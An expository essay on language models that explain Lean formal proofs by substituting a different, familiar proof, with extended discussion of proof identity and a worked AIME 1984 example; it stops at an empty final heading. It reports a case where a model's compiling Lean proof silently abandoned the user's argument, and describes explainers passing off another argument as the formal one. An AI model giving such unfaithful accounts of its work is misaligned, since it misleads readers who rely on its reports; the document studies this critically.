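# When a language model explains a formal proof by giving a different, familiar proof

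## What a substituted explanation is and why it matters

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. Lean is the name of both one such language and its proof assistant. AI systems now write formal proofs by themselves, sometimes of theorems that nobody had proved before. These proofs may contain thousands of lines that no person has read. A mathematician who wants to know how one works can ask a language model to explain it in ordinary prose. The model may reply with a different correct proof of the same theorem, perhaps one from a textbook. This is substitution, and it is hard to notice because every mathematical statement in the reply can be true.

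### A three-line proof in Lean

The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even takes three lines in Lean, below the line that states it:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, add_add_add_comm]⟩
```

The statement, on the top line, introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and the hypotheses `ha`, that `a` is even, and `hb`, that `b` is even. The goal is to prove `Even (a + b)`. Mathlib, the library of definitions and proved results that most Lean proofs draw on, defines a number as even if it equals `r + r` for some `r`.

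The three lines after `by` are tactics, commands that transform the hypotheses and the goal until nothing is left to prove. The first `obtain` unpacks `ha` into a number r and the fact `hr` that a = r + r. The next line does the same for b, with the number s. The last line gives r + s as the number whose double is a + b. That leaves a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which the tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") proves by replacing a with r + r and b with s + s, then regrouping the four terms. The regrouping uses `add_add_add_comm`, a lemma already proved in the Mathlib library.

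Lean turns these tactics into a proof term, one long expression in its underlying logic. The kernel, a small program that only checks proof terms, then checks it. The Lean language reference explains that because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Automation tactics do far more than `rw`. Each runs a search or calculation from a single command, and the source text shows none of the steps.

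In prose, the three lines become:

> Since a and b are even, a = r + r and b = s + s for some r and s. Then a + b = (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s), so a + b is even.

Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) print nearly the same sentences beside a longer Lean proof of this theorem in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*. Lean users call translating formal proofs into natural language "informalization". The aim is to produce what *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) calls ordinary mathematical language, the mixture of words and symbols in textbooks and research papers. One participant in Cīrulis's thread *Reverse direction* (2025), on the Lean community's forum, objects to the term because "informal" suggests to mathematicians that the work is not done for real.

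The solver is the system that found the formal proof, and the explainer is the language model that describes it in informal prose. The same model can be both.

### Substitution and the faults that resemble it

Suppose an explainer receives the three lines above and writes this:

> An even number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of its terms, and 0 + 0 = 0. So a + b leaves remainder 0 and is even.

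The prose proof is valid and familiar, but it uses division and remainders, which do not appear in the Lean text. It also omits the one idea the Lean text does contain, that r + s is half of a + b. If the explainer offers this proof as an account of the Lean proof, it has substituted a different proof for the one it was meant to explain.

Substitution means giving a different argument for the same theorem and presenting it as the argument of the formal proof. An explainer that says it is giving its own easier proof has done nothing wrong, and saying so takes little effort. For example, Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, retells in prose a Lean proof that came from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. A table matches the lemmas in the prose with their counterparts in the Lean file. At one point the Lean file uses a corollary where the prose applies the underlying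 counting lemma directly. Sothanaphan notes this difference in a two-sentence remark, so readers are not misled about the file.

A false step is a different problem from a substituted proof. An explainer that gave r · s as half of a + b would be wrong about the mathematics, and a careful reader could catch the error without opening the Lean file.

An explanation that leaves out a step for brevity still gives the same argument, as when the prose goes straight to (r + s) + (r + s) without mentioning regrouping. In research writing, the omitted part can be long. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) is a human-written account of a theorem about Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in number theory, that the AI system AxiomProver had already proved in Lean. More than 1,000 of the Lean file's roughly 3,500 lines establish a bound on the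 denominators of those fractions. The bound follows from the classical von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which the paper simply cites. This citation abbreviates the Lean proof, because AxiomProver derived the von Staudt–Clausen theorem in that run. In a separate run, which gave an explicit constant, AxiomProver reached the same bound without the theorem, so the same citation in an explanation of that run's file would substitute a different argument at that step. Telling an abbreviation from a substitution therefore requires checking the formal proof, since the prose can be identical in both cases.

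Two accounts can also present the same argument in finer or coarser steps. The Lean tutorial from ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, uses six lines for the even-numbers theorem, and Hattrori and colleagues set up an intermediate equation and prove it with three separate rewrites. All of these versions pick r + s and regroup. A prose account that walked through every use of the associative law would be tedious, but it would still describe the same proof.

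### Why the usual checks miss it

A careful reviewer can miss a substituted explanation even after confirming that Lean accepts the file, matching the theorem in the prose to the one in the file, and finding no mistake in the prose, because none of these checks compares the two arguments. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that formal verification certifies only that a formalized argument establishes a formal statement. Lean's logic also treats all proofs of the same statement as equal.

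The clearest recorded case runs in the opposite direction, from prose into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows an exchange in which a user gave GPT-6 Astra a correct proof that $\operatorname{tr}(A^2) \ge 0$ for every real symmetric matrix A (the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries) and asked for that argument in Lean. The user's proof diagonalises A, which means changing coordinates until only the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ remain, on the diagonal; the trace is then $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. The model's Lean proof compiled, but it doesn't diagonalise A. It uses the symmetry $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ to write the trace as $\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2$. Bastounis and colleagues call the two proofs completely different, which is a little strong given that both end in a sum of squares, and one exchange doesn't show how often this happens. The mechanism is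 plain, though, because a model that revises its Lean text until the kernel accepts it has met the only criterion anyone set, and that criterion doesn't include keeping the user's reasoning.

No mechanical test can check whether a prose explanation of a Lean proof is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues consider translating a Lean proof back into prose as a remedy for their own problem, but conclude that this only moves the difficulty, because someone must then show that the back-translation is faithful.

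*AIProver* (2026), by contrast, argues that informalization is much safer than formalization, because a formal proof names each fact it uses and the writer only has to put that information into prose. It says the errors are mostly omissions or loose paraphrases, which a judge can catch by comparing the explanation with the proof. This account fits the even-numbers proof well. It fits less well when a proof relies on automation tactics, because the source text then leaves out the facts they used. The judge in *AIProver*, a model called CriticLeanGPT, was trained to decide whether a piece of Lean captures the meaning of a prose *statement*. A substituted proof has the right statement, so this training gives no particular reason to expect the judge to notice a change of argument.

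There are almost no counts of substitution itself. The closest comes from Hattrori and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, turn formal versions of 17 calculus-textbook proofs back into prose. The model first described each Lean step and then condensed the descriptions. When it condensed them all at once, four of the 17 results contained reasoning absent from the original, substantial logical faults, or both. Since some of these may be plain errors, fewer than four may involve substitution. A second method, which condensed the proof piece by piece, showed no significant deviations. The researchers also scored how many of the original proof's key points each result conveyed, but this barely distinguished the two methods, with the first scoring 0.833 out of 1 and the second 0.857.

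### What the reader loses

The most obvious thing a substituted explanation can hide is a new technique. In 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that had been open for about 60 years, and the model solved it. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that everyone had started with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had thought to try on this problem. It wrote the proof in poor prose, which an expert had to sift through. If the proof had been in Lean, and an explainer had described the standard opening instead of the actual one, the explanation would have hidden the part specialists most wanted to see. The explainer could hardly have substituted a familiar proof of the whole theorem, because none existed.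 With new theorems, an explainer is more likely to substitute familiar arguments for individual lemmas that have textbook proofs, as with the Bernoulli denominators.

A substituted explanation can also hide a proof's lack of insight. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* warns of "odorless" proofs, written by systems trained only on formal correctness, that pass verification but explain little. Explaining such a proof with a different, well-chosen textbook argument would make it look illuminating.

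The reader is also misled about what the proof assumes. If the matrix example were reversed, so that the Lean proof used symmetry and the explainer wrote the diagonalisation, the reader would conclude that the result depends on the spectral theorem, which guarantees the change of coordinates but fails over the rational numbers. The actual proof needs symmetry and the fact that squares are never negative, and it would carry over to many other number systems.

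At research level the mismatch is harder to see. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean repository for its announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared some of the estimates in the two:

- For one inverse operator, the paper controls m derivatives of the output with m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.
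- For a term involving pressure, the paper cites a result on Riesz transforms, operators that help express pressure through velocity. The Lean proof avoids that result, splits the integral differently, and arrives at a different bound.

They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. But a mathematician who builds on the four-derivative estimate because "Lean checked it" is relying on a result that the cited Lean theorem does not establish.

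A substituted explanation also leaves readers believing they understand how the machine proved the theorem. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis argues that verification in Lean may deprive mathematics of the insight it normally draws from proofs, since people cannot always follow what Lean accepts. François Charton, of the company AxiomMath, answers that a Lean proof can be translated back into lemmas and prose that a mathematician can engage with. His answer holds only if the translation preserves the ideas of that particular proof. If the model substitutes a familiar proof, readers gain insight that mathematicians already had and credit it to the solver.

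### When any correct proof will do

One could reply that a substituted explanation doesn't matter if the theorem is true. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which applies Lean to system identification (fitting mathematical models to dynamical systems), comes close to this position. In its account, once people have confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, correctness depends only on Lean's kernel.

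That is right for many uses. An engineer who relies on an error bound needs only the bound, and a mathematician who quotes a theorem as a step in other work needs only its statement. A student who wonders why the sum of two even numbers is even learns as much from an argument about remainders as from one that uses r + s. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) criticizes machine-verified proofs that nobody can read for transmitting only one bit, verified or not verified. That bit is enough for the engineer, and a substituted explanation does no harm as long as nobody treats its intermediate claims as machine-checked.

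A substituted explanation fails readers who need to know how the formal proof itself works. They may want to adapt its method, borrow an intermediate estimate, find the weakest assumptions that suffice, or decide whether the solver has done anything new. It also fails an auditor who suspects that the proof succeeded only because of a mistake in the formal statement, since a sound textbook argument would hide the mistake. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* proposes that the effort saved on line-by-line checking go to judging whether the result is significant and its proof insightful, but readers can't judge whether a proof is insightful from an explanation of a different one.

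## Deciding whether two proofs make the same argument

An explanation is a substitution only if its argument differs from the one in the formal proof, and mathematicians have no agreed test for when two arguments differ. The remainder proof and the r + s proof were easy to tell apart, but proofs that share some ideas are harder.

For his 1900 Paris lecture, David Hilbert considered adding a 24th problem to his list of 23, but he left it in his notebook. Straßburger translates the entry in *The Problem of Proof Identity*. Hilbert wanted criteria for the simplicity of proofs, and he thought that anyone with two proofs of one theorem should keep working until they had either turned the first into the second or found which assumptions and tools made them different. His sentence contains two tests. One reduces both proofs to a standard form and compares the results, while the other lists what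 each proof relies on. The tests can give opposite results for the same pair of proofs, and the standard example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

### Three proofs that there are infinitely many primes

Euclid's proof multiplies the members of any finite set S of primes and adds 1. The result, $\prod S + 1$, has a least prime factor q. Each prime in S divides $\prod S$, so it cannot also divide $\prod S + 1$, and therefore q is not in S. So no finite set contains every prime. From {2, 3, 5, 7}, for example, the proof produces 211. ThatsMaths' *A Topological Proof of Euclid’s Theorem* (2023) points out that the argument is a procedure for finding a new prime, though textbooks often present it as a proof by contradiction.

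Goldbach's 1730 proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the Fermat numbers $F_i = 2^{2^i} + 1$, which begin 3, 5, 17, 257. No two of them share a prime factor, because $F_n - 2$ is the product of all the earlier Fermat numbers. A shared prime factor would therefore have to divide 2, but every Fermat number is odd. If there were only k primes, two of the first k + 1 Fermat numbers would have the same least prime factor, which is impossible.

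Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology, which starts from a choice of which sets count as "open". He calls a set of integers open if each member a belongs to a whole arithmetic progression a, a ± m, a ± 2m and so on that lies in the set, so every non-empty open set is infinite. The integers that a prime p does not divide form an open set, because they make up p − 1 progressions with difference p. *Furstenberg’s topological proof of the infinitude of primes* (2010) illustrates this with difference 4, where the integers outside …, 1, 5, 9, … fall into three such progressions. If there were only finitely many primes, the integers that no prime divides would be the overlap of finitely many open sets, which is always open. But those integers are just 1 and −1, and a set of two numbers is not open.

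On a first reading, Goldbach's proof resembles Euclid's because both construct numbers that must have new prime factors. Conrad holds in *The “Topological” Proof of the Infinitude of Primes* that Furstenberg's proof rests on the same idea as Euclid's, although it looks unrelated to either proof at first. The connection appears when one checks that the overlap of open sets is open. No prime divides 1, so for each prime p in S, the integers that p does not divide include the progression 1, 1 ± p, 1 ± 2p, and so on. All of these progressions contain the one that starts at 1 and has difference $\prod S$. Its next member is $\prod S + 1$, Euclid's number.

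Suppose a solver produces Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes in Lean, and the explainer writes out Euclid's. Whether this is a substitution depends on the test used to decide if two proofs make the same argument.

### Reducing both proofs to a standard form

Proof theorists usually answer the question with normal forms. To normalise a proof, one replaces each use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof and removes any detours, until no such step remains. Two proofs count as the same if they end up identical. (A second approach, which Straßburger lists under the name generality, compares proofs as maps in an algebraic structure. For some logics it agrees with normal forms.)

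The method works well on small differences of presentation. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, wrote Euclid's proof twice for a small proof checker he had built, once directly and once as a lemma followed by a corollary. Seven reduction steps brought the second version to the same normal form as the first.

Whether Furstenberg's proof makes the same argument as Euclid's depends on how many of its lemmas are unfolded. Straßburger reports that removing every lemma, an operation called cut elimination, leaves Euclid's original proof. Nikolaou found different normal forms for the two proofs because he left the lemmas of his shared library folded. Full unfolding is less suitable for judging explanations. It can turn a one-page proof into one larger than the universe, and it removes lemmas, which Straßburger considers crucial information that should stay. An explanation without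 any lemmas would lack most of what a mathematician wants to read.

He proposes four requirements for any satisfactory notion of proof identity:

1. A computer can decide whether two proofs are the same in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.
2. Two proofs that count as the same differ in size by at most a polynomial factor.
3. The notion also covers partial proofs, including those that leave out a pure computation.
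4. The notion does not depend on the formal system in which someone wrote the proofs.

These requirements are harder to meet than they look. Two proofs in a standard logical calculus may differ only in the order of their steps, and even recognising that can be computationally infeasible. For an explainer of Lean proofs, the third requirement matters whenever an automation tactic hides a calculation, and the fourth always matters because the explainer writes in prose. According to Straßburger, every existing notion of proof identity compares proofs within a single formal system.

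Straßburger gives an example of what a comparison across proof systems would have to preserve. He assumes that A holds, that A implies B, that either A is false or C holds, and that B and C together imply D. He then proves D in several notations, including a script for the proof assistant Coq, and the results look nothing alike. All of them use A twice, once to get B and once to get C, and then use B and C to get D. A prose account that reports this pattern describes all of these proofs. Nobody has yet found a general, notation-independent mathematical description of such a pattern, though Straßburger regards Hughes's combinatorial proofs as a first step.

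### Comparing what the proofs use

The second half of Hilbert's sentence leads to a test that a computer can run on real files. A formal proof names the lemmas it uses, those lemmas rest on other lemmas and definitions, and so on down to the foundations. The full collection is the proof's dependency closure. Nikolaou compares the closures $D_A$ and $D_B$ of two proofs by their Jaccard distance:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|D_A \cap D_B|}{|D_A \cup D_B|}$$

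The similarity score is the number of items in both closures divided by the number in at least one of them. A score of 1 means the closures are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

His test bed contains five formal proofs that no finite set is exactly the set of primes: Euclid's proof, the lemma-and-corollary version of it, a version with finer steps, Goldbach's proof and Furstenberg's. He tried 19 measures of distance on them. The simplest, which counts the edits needed to turn one proof's text tree into another's, was useless. It gave the lemma-and-corollary version a similarity of 0.512 to Euclid's proof, Goldbach's 0.500 and Furstenberg's 0.514, so moving a few lines into a lemma lowered the score about as much as changing the whole argument. Comparing dependency closures worked much better, with scores of 1.000 for the lemma-and-corollary version, 0.429 for Goldbach's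 proof and 0.333 for Furstenberg's.

That ordering matches most people's intuition, but Furstenberg's proof scores lower than Goldbach's only because it uses more items that Euclid's doesn't. Euclid's closure has 13 items, Goldbach's 17 and Furstenberg's 23. The scores imply that Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs each share 9 items with Euclid's, which gives 9/21 for Goldbach's and 9/27 for Furstenberg's. Both also directly cite the same two of Euclid's lemmas, that the least factor of a number above 1 is prime and that it divides the number.

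Comparing the concepts used in the proofs separates them more directly. Nikolaou labelled each lemma with codes from the standard subject catalogue of mathematics and measured how close the subjects of two proofs are. Goldbach's proof scored 0.652 against Euclid's and Furstenberg's scored 0.407, as expected, since Goldbach's uses number theory and Furstenberg's uses topology. This measure depends on someone assigning the codes sensibly. In Lean, he took the subjects from the folders of the Mathlib library instead, and Furstenberg's proof drew nothing from the topology folder because its author had built the topology from scratch inside the proof. An explainer that inferred the subject from that file's library citations would miss the main idea.

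### Comparing what the proofs compute

A proof that every finite set of primes misses one can be run as a program that takes a set and returns a missing prime, which logicians call a witness. Nikolaou ran his proofs on all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes. Furstenberg's proof returned the same prime as Euclid's every time. For {2, 3, 5, 7}, both returned 211. For that set, Goldbach's proof checked the least prime factors of successive Fermat numbers, 3, 5 and then 17, and returned 17, the first one missing from the set. It agreed with Euclid's proof on only 16% of the subsets.

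Goldbach's proof is closer to Euclid's than Furstenberg's is in its dependencies and subject matter. But Furstenberg's proof computes the same witness as Euclid's, while Goldbach's computes a very different one. An explainer that describes Furstenberg's proof by giving Euclid's is therefore right about which prime the proof finds but wrong about which concepts and lemmas lead to it.

The agreement on all 1,024 sets depends on a choice that Furstenberg's proof leaves open, as Nikolaou's own test showed. The proof uses only the fact that a non-empty open set contains arbitrarily large numbers, so running it requires picking one. Nikolaou first picked the next member of the progression after 1, which is $\prod S + 1$. When he picked the one after that, $2\prod S + 1$, the two proofs disagreed on every test set. For {2, 3}, Furstenberg's proof now gave 13, while Euclid's gave 7. The first choice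 is the natural one and matches the unwinding above.

The witness test can also distinguish proofs that mathematicians treat as the same. In *Kummer's Restatement of Euclid's Proof*, Caldwell presents a version that subtracts 1 from the product of the primes. The contradiction is the same as in Euclid's version, because a prime that divides both the product and the product minus 1 would divide 1. But for {2, 3}, this version gives 5, whereas Euclid's gives 7. An explainer that wrote +1 where the Lean file had −1 would have made a small mistake, but few readers would say it gave a different argument.

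### Asking what else the argument proves

In *PhD position in proof theory at the University of Bath*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Shipman (2020) describes another test, the "scope test", which he and John Conway used to tell apart seven proofs that √2 is irrational. By this test, two proofs differ if they generalise to different sets of numbers.

The familiar parity proof starts from the assumption that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so a² = 2b². Then a is even, say a = 2c, which gives b² = 2c², so b is even too and the fraction was not in lowest terms. The same reasoning covers √6. It fails for √3, because parity alone does not rule out a² = 3b² when a and b are both odd. Another proof uses the fact that if a/b is in lowest terms, then so is a²/b², which can equal a whole number only if b = 1. This covers the square root of every whole number that is not a perfect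 square. The University of Adelaide's maths-learning blog makes the same remark about a proof that relies on reducing fractions.

The scope test suits readers who want to reuse a method. It explains why the two proofs about the trace of a symmetric matrix were worth distinguishing, since one works in number systems where the other fails. An examiner can also use it to question an explainer. But the test still depends on the judgement it was meant to replace. The parity proof does cover √3 if one changes "even" to "divisible by 3", and someone then has to decide whether the altered proof is still the parity proof.

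### What mathematicians mean by "essentially the same"

Mathematicians routinely judge whether two proofs make the same argument. Timothy Gowers wrote a blog post on when two proofs are essentially the same, and much of the later informal debate refers to it. In a thread that Roberts (2011) began on the nForum, a discussion site for category theorists, David Corfield remarked that people can often tell at once whether a new proof is a minor variant or radically new, but have no formal tools for saying why. He was sympathetic to Terence Tao's suggestion, made in a comment on Gowers's post, of comparing proofs by their concepts.

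Zoran Škoda objected in the same thread that Tao had conflated a researcher's initial sketch with the substance of the finished proof, when the hardest twist is often in the details. His example comes from the theory of motives, in algebraic geometry. For decades people had wanted to build the theory by imitating a standard construction from topology, but direct imitation produced nothing sensible. Vladimir Voevodsky followed the same outline and succeeded because he had found the right technical machinery to carry it out. An explanation of his proof that gave only the outline would describe the failed attempts equally well. For Škoda, two proofs are similar when their hard facts are parallel. This is also a good standard for explaining a long Lean file.

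Sameness in this everyday sense may not be transitive. God Plays Dice (2008), a mathematics blog, connects Gowers's question with when two programs express the same algorithm, where a series of small, individually harmless changes can lead from one algorithm to a different one. The same could happen when a model rewrites its explanation several times. Each draft may look faithful to the previous one, so the final draft needs to be checked against the Lean file itself.

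Whether two proofs count as the same also depends on who is judging. A contributor to *Only one proof*, another thread on the Foundations of Mathematics list, argues that reducing proofs to their essence is a poor way to classify them, because the differences look smaller to people with stronger intellects. Asked whether two computer-assisted proofs of the four-colour theorem are essentially the same, the contributor answers yes and no, noting that both rely on the same crucial idea of a set of unavoidable, reducible configurations. According to *This proof which is not one* (2025), mathematicians tend to regard a Greek geometric proof rewritten in algebra as the same proof, while historians tend not to.

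### The comparison in Lean

Lean has its own official answer, which is that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. One line is enough to prove this:

```lean
theorem all_proofs_equal {P : Prop} (p q : P) : p = q := rfl
```

In Lean, any two proofs of the same statement are equal, a rule logicians call proof irrelevance. The proof `rfl` is enough to show this, and `rfl` succeeds only when the kernel already treats the two sides of an equation as the same thing. The rule is convenient because it makes the number 4 paired with one proof that it is even equal to 4 paired with another. But it is useless for detecting whether a model has substituted a different proof. Nikolaou tested 70 pairs of proofs in Lean, each pair proving the same theorem, and the kernel accepted all 70 as equal, including Euclid's and Furstenberg's. Straßburger dismisses this notion of identity as trivial. Roberts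 adds that it doesn't fit how mathematicians behave, since they rarely find a proof and then keep only the knowledge that the statement is true.

Despite proof irrelevance, Lean stores a separate proof term for each proof, and another program can read and compare these terms. Nikolaou did this for 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2, and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. He first classified each proof by whether he considered it the same as a base proof, a finer-grained version of it, similar to it or dissimilar. Averaged over the three theorems, the similarity of dependency closures was 1.000 for the "same" proofs, 0.656 for the "similar" ones and 0.447 for the "dissimilar" ones. Normal forms were a worse test of identity than they had been in his small checker. None of the three "same" pairs shared a normal form, because Lean's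 tactics turn even slightly different wordings into different proof terms.

The averages hide some awkward individual results. For the primes, the similarities to Euclid's proof came out as follows.

| Proof | In Nikolaou's small checker | In Lean with Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid, as lemma and corollary | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Euclid, in finer steps | 0.750 | 0.71 |
| Goldbach | 0.429 | 0.88 |
| Furstenberg | 0.333 | 0.70 |
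| Euclid-style proof cited from Mathlib | not included | 0.66 |
| Divergence of the sum of 1/p, cited from Mathlib | not included | 0.33 |

In Lean, Furstenberg's proof scores higher than Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument, which takes the least prime factor of n! + 1. Mathlib's version is short because it cites a library theorem that already contains the argument. Its closure has 3,667 items, against 5,435 for the spelled-out proof, and the score implies that about 3,600 items appear in both. The low score therefore comes from the additional items the longer proof uses. Nikolaou treats proof by citation as the main known weakness of the measure. This weakness matters for machine-written proofs, which can cite a powerful library theorem and finish in two lines.

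A similarity score of 0.5 is not evidence that two proofs share an argument. In his Lean data, proofs of different theorems had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.58 for proofs of the same theorem, because everything in Mathlib rests on a common base.

Inspecting the closure can show what the scores leave out. The last proof in the table derives the infinitude of primes from the divergence of the sum of their reciprocals, an argument associated with Euler and Erdős. A mathematician would correctly describe this argument as independent of Euclid's, but the Mathlib version is not. The library's proof of divergence uses a lemma about numbers with only small prime factors, and that lemma depends on the library's Euclid-style theorem.

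All of this work is by one researcher, Nikolaou, and covers elementary theorems with five or six alternative proofs of each. He chose the roles himself, so his findings show how well each measure agrees with his own judgement. He has prepared a survey that would ask mathematicians to rate 51 pairs of proofs from 1 to 7, but has not yet reported any ratings. Anthropic's model Claude gave him substantial help, proposing candidate measures and writing the code. He compared formal proofs only with each other. To apply dependency closures to a prose explanation, someone must first work out which results the prose relies on.

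### Choosing the test to fit the reader

Nikolaou concludes that a single number is not enough to compare two proofs and recommends a profile, which states where they agree and where they differ. This suggests judging an explanation by finding out what the reader intends to do with the proof, then checking that the explanation preserves whatever that use depends on. The table applies this test to an explainer that receives Furstenberg's proof and presents Euclid's argument as Furstenberg's.

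| What the reader wants | What the explanation must preserve | Does Euclid's proof serve? |
|---|---|---|
| To know why the theorem is true | Correctness | Yes |
| To extract a new prime, or a bound on its size | The computed witness | Yes, with the natural choice of element |
| To learn whether the solver had an unusual idea | The concepts and main lemmas | No, because the topology disappears |
| To find out which library results the file relies on | The dependency closure | No |
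| To use the method on another problem | The scope of the argument | Only if both arguments extend to that problem |

When the explainer doesn't know who will read its account, as is often the case, it should follow the concepts and main lemmas of the formal proof. A reader can simplify a faithful account but can't recover a topological argument from one that never mentions topology. The explainer can also add the connection it has noticed in a single sentence that is correct by both tests, such as "The proof defines a topology on the integers; when unwound, it finds a prime factor of Euclid's number."

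## Recovering the argument from the formal proof

An explainer can follow the concepts and main lemmas of a formal proof only after someone has found out what they are. Reading the Lean file helps, but it can be a poor guide to what happens when Lean runs it. The most common automation tactic, `simp`, simplifies a goal by repeatedly applying known equations. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), a set of algebra benchmarks for AI provers, describes the results of complex `simp` calls as highly unpredictable unless one runs them. Language models are bad at predicting what Lean will do in general. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on odd-looking Lean snippets, all of which compile, by asking whether each would. GPT-5.5 answered correctly 58% of the time, and none of the other three did better than 18%. Anyone who wants to know what a proof does should therefore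 run it and record what happens.

### What to extract

The work goes as follows, in the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib that the solver used.

1. Read the theorem's statement, along with every definition it relies on that the project introduced itself.
2. List the intermediate claims. In Lean these are the separate lemmas and the lines that begin with `have`, which state a fact before proving it.
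3. Record the goal before and after each tactic. Lean editors show it beside the text, and the command `trace_state` prints it.
4. Trace the automation tactics. Writing `simp?` instead of `simp` makes Lean print the lemmas that the call used, and a trace option prints each rewrite in order. `nlinarith` proves equations and inequalities by multiplying and adding known ones, so the thing to record there is the combination it found.
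5. List the library results and hypotheses in the finished proof term, which mentions them even where the source text doesn't.
6. Mark the steps that carry the argument. Delete a step, or replace it with one call to an automation tactic, and rerun the file. If the proof still compiles, the step was probably housekeeping, although the tactic may have found a different route to the same goal.

The first and fifth steps need different parts of the same dependency graph. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that maps the definitions and results a project adds to Mathlib and separates those that can change what a theorem means from those that only its proof uses. The map for a theorem about Brownian motion has 227 items, of which 14 can affect the meaning. The map for one version of the prime number theorem has 309, of which only the theorem itself can. The tool lets a person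 check only the items that matter to the statement. An explainer needs those items too, but most of the argument is in the items that the tool removes.

### A worked example: AIME 1984 Problem 1

The first problem of the 1984 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest, concerns 98 numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{98}$, each 1 more than the one before. Their sum is 137, and the task is to find $a_2 + a_4 + \dots + a_{98}$.

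The familiar solution pairs the odd-numbered and even-numbered terms. Let S be the sum of the even-numbered terms and T the sum of the odd-numbered ones. Each of the 49 even-numbered terms is 1 more than the term before it, so S = T + 49. The two sums cover every term, so S + T = 137. Adding the equations gives 2S = 186, so S = 93.

In 2022 Polu and colleagues trained a language model similar to GPT-3 that proved this answer in Lean 3, the predecessor of Lean 4, and remarked that its proof was rather short compared with a human's. In *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1*, the blogger betaveros traced the proof to find out why. The human version roughly follows the pairing argument. The model's has 13 tactics and no `have` lines, so it states no intermediate claims and the second step of the procedure yields nothing.

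The formal statement assumes that a sequence u satisfies u(n + 1) = u(n) + 1 for every natural number n, and that u(1) + … + u(98) = 137. The sequence starts at u(0), a term the contest problem doesn't have, because counting from 0 is easier in Lean. Printing the goal between tactics shows what each one contributes.

| Tactics, in order | Effect |
|---|---|
| `revert_all` | Moves the hypotheses into the goal, so that later tactics simplify them too |
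| `simp [finset.sum_range_succ]` | Writes the two sums out as 98 and 49 separate terms |
| `ring`, then two `simp` calls | Tidy the expanded sums and their indices |
| `rintro p`, `revert p` | Take the sequence out of the goal and put it back, with no net effect |
| `simp [add_comm]` | Rearranges terms again |
| `intros p hp` | Names the sequence `p` and the rule for its next term `hp` |
| `simp [hp]`, `ring_nf` | Reduce every term to the starting value plus a number, and collect the results |
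| `intros`, `nlinarith` | Derive the answer from the hypothesis |

Two of these lines do nearly all the work. The lemma `finset.sum_range_succ` splits the last term off a sum. `simp` applies it to the sum of 98 terms, then to the remaining 97, and continues until no sum is left. Later, `simp [hp]` replaces u(98) by u(97) + 1, then by u(96) + 2, and so on down to u(0) + 98, and it does the same to every other term. Writing a for u(0), the hypothesis has become

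$$98a + 4851 = 137$$

and the sum that the problem asks for has become 49a + 2450.

The source text contains neither 4851 nor 2450. They appear only when Lean runs the proof. At no point does a goal isolate the sum of the odd-numbered terms, which the pairing argument can't do without. A faithful explanation could read:

> Using the rule, we can write each term in both sums as *a* plus a number. Adding up the numbers turns the hypothesis into 98*a* + 4851 = 137 and the required sum into 49*a* + 2450. Solving the first equation gives *a* = −2357/49, so 49*a* = −2357 and the required sum is −2357 + 2450 = 93.

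Even this version tidies the last step a little, since `nlinarith` doesn't need the value of a. Halving the first equation already gives 49a = −2357.

A mathematician who saw the number 4851 might want to improve the explanation by noting that it is the triangular number 1 + 2 + … + 98, which equals 98 · 99 / 2. betaveros points out that a person could solve the problem with this formula but that the Lean proof doesn't use it. Lean reduces each term separately and adds the constants one after another.

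The scope test shows that the Lean proof and the familiar arguments generalise differently. If the problem had 2m terms instead of 98, the pairing argument and the triangular-number formula would still work, but the Lean proof would fail at its second tactic, because `simp` can't write out a sum of unknown length. A reader who had seen the formula in the explanation would wrongly expect the Lean proof to generalise. If instead the 97 differences between neighbouring terms were an irregular list of known numbers, writing out the terms would still work, but the pairing argument and the formula would both need changes. An explainer can mention the formula and state in the same sentence that Lean adds the constants one at a time.

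betaveros also found a proof of four tactics that works in the same version of Lean. It makes one `simp` call with the splitting lemma, the sequence rule and a lemma about doubling, and then finishes with `nlinarith` as before. That is good evidence that the other tactics were housekeeping. It also shows why the version matters: the proof ran in Lean 3.39.1, but the last release of Lean 3 rejected it with a complaint that the doubling lemma had nothing to do.

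### Finding the key step in a cluttered proof

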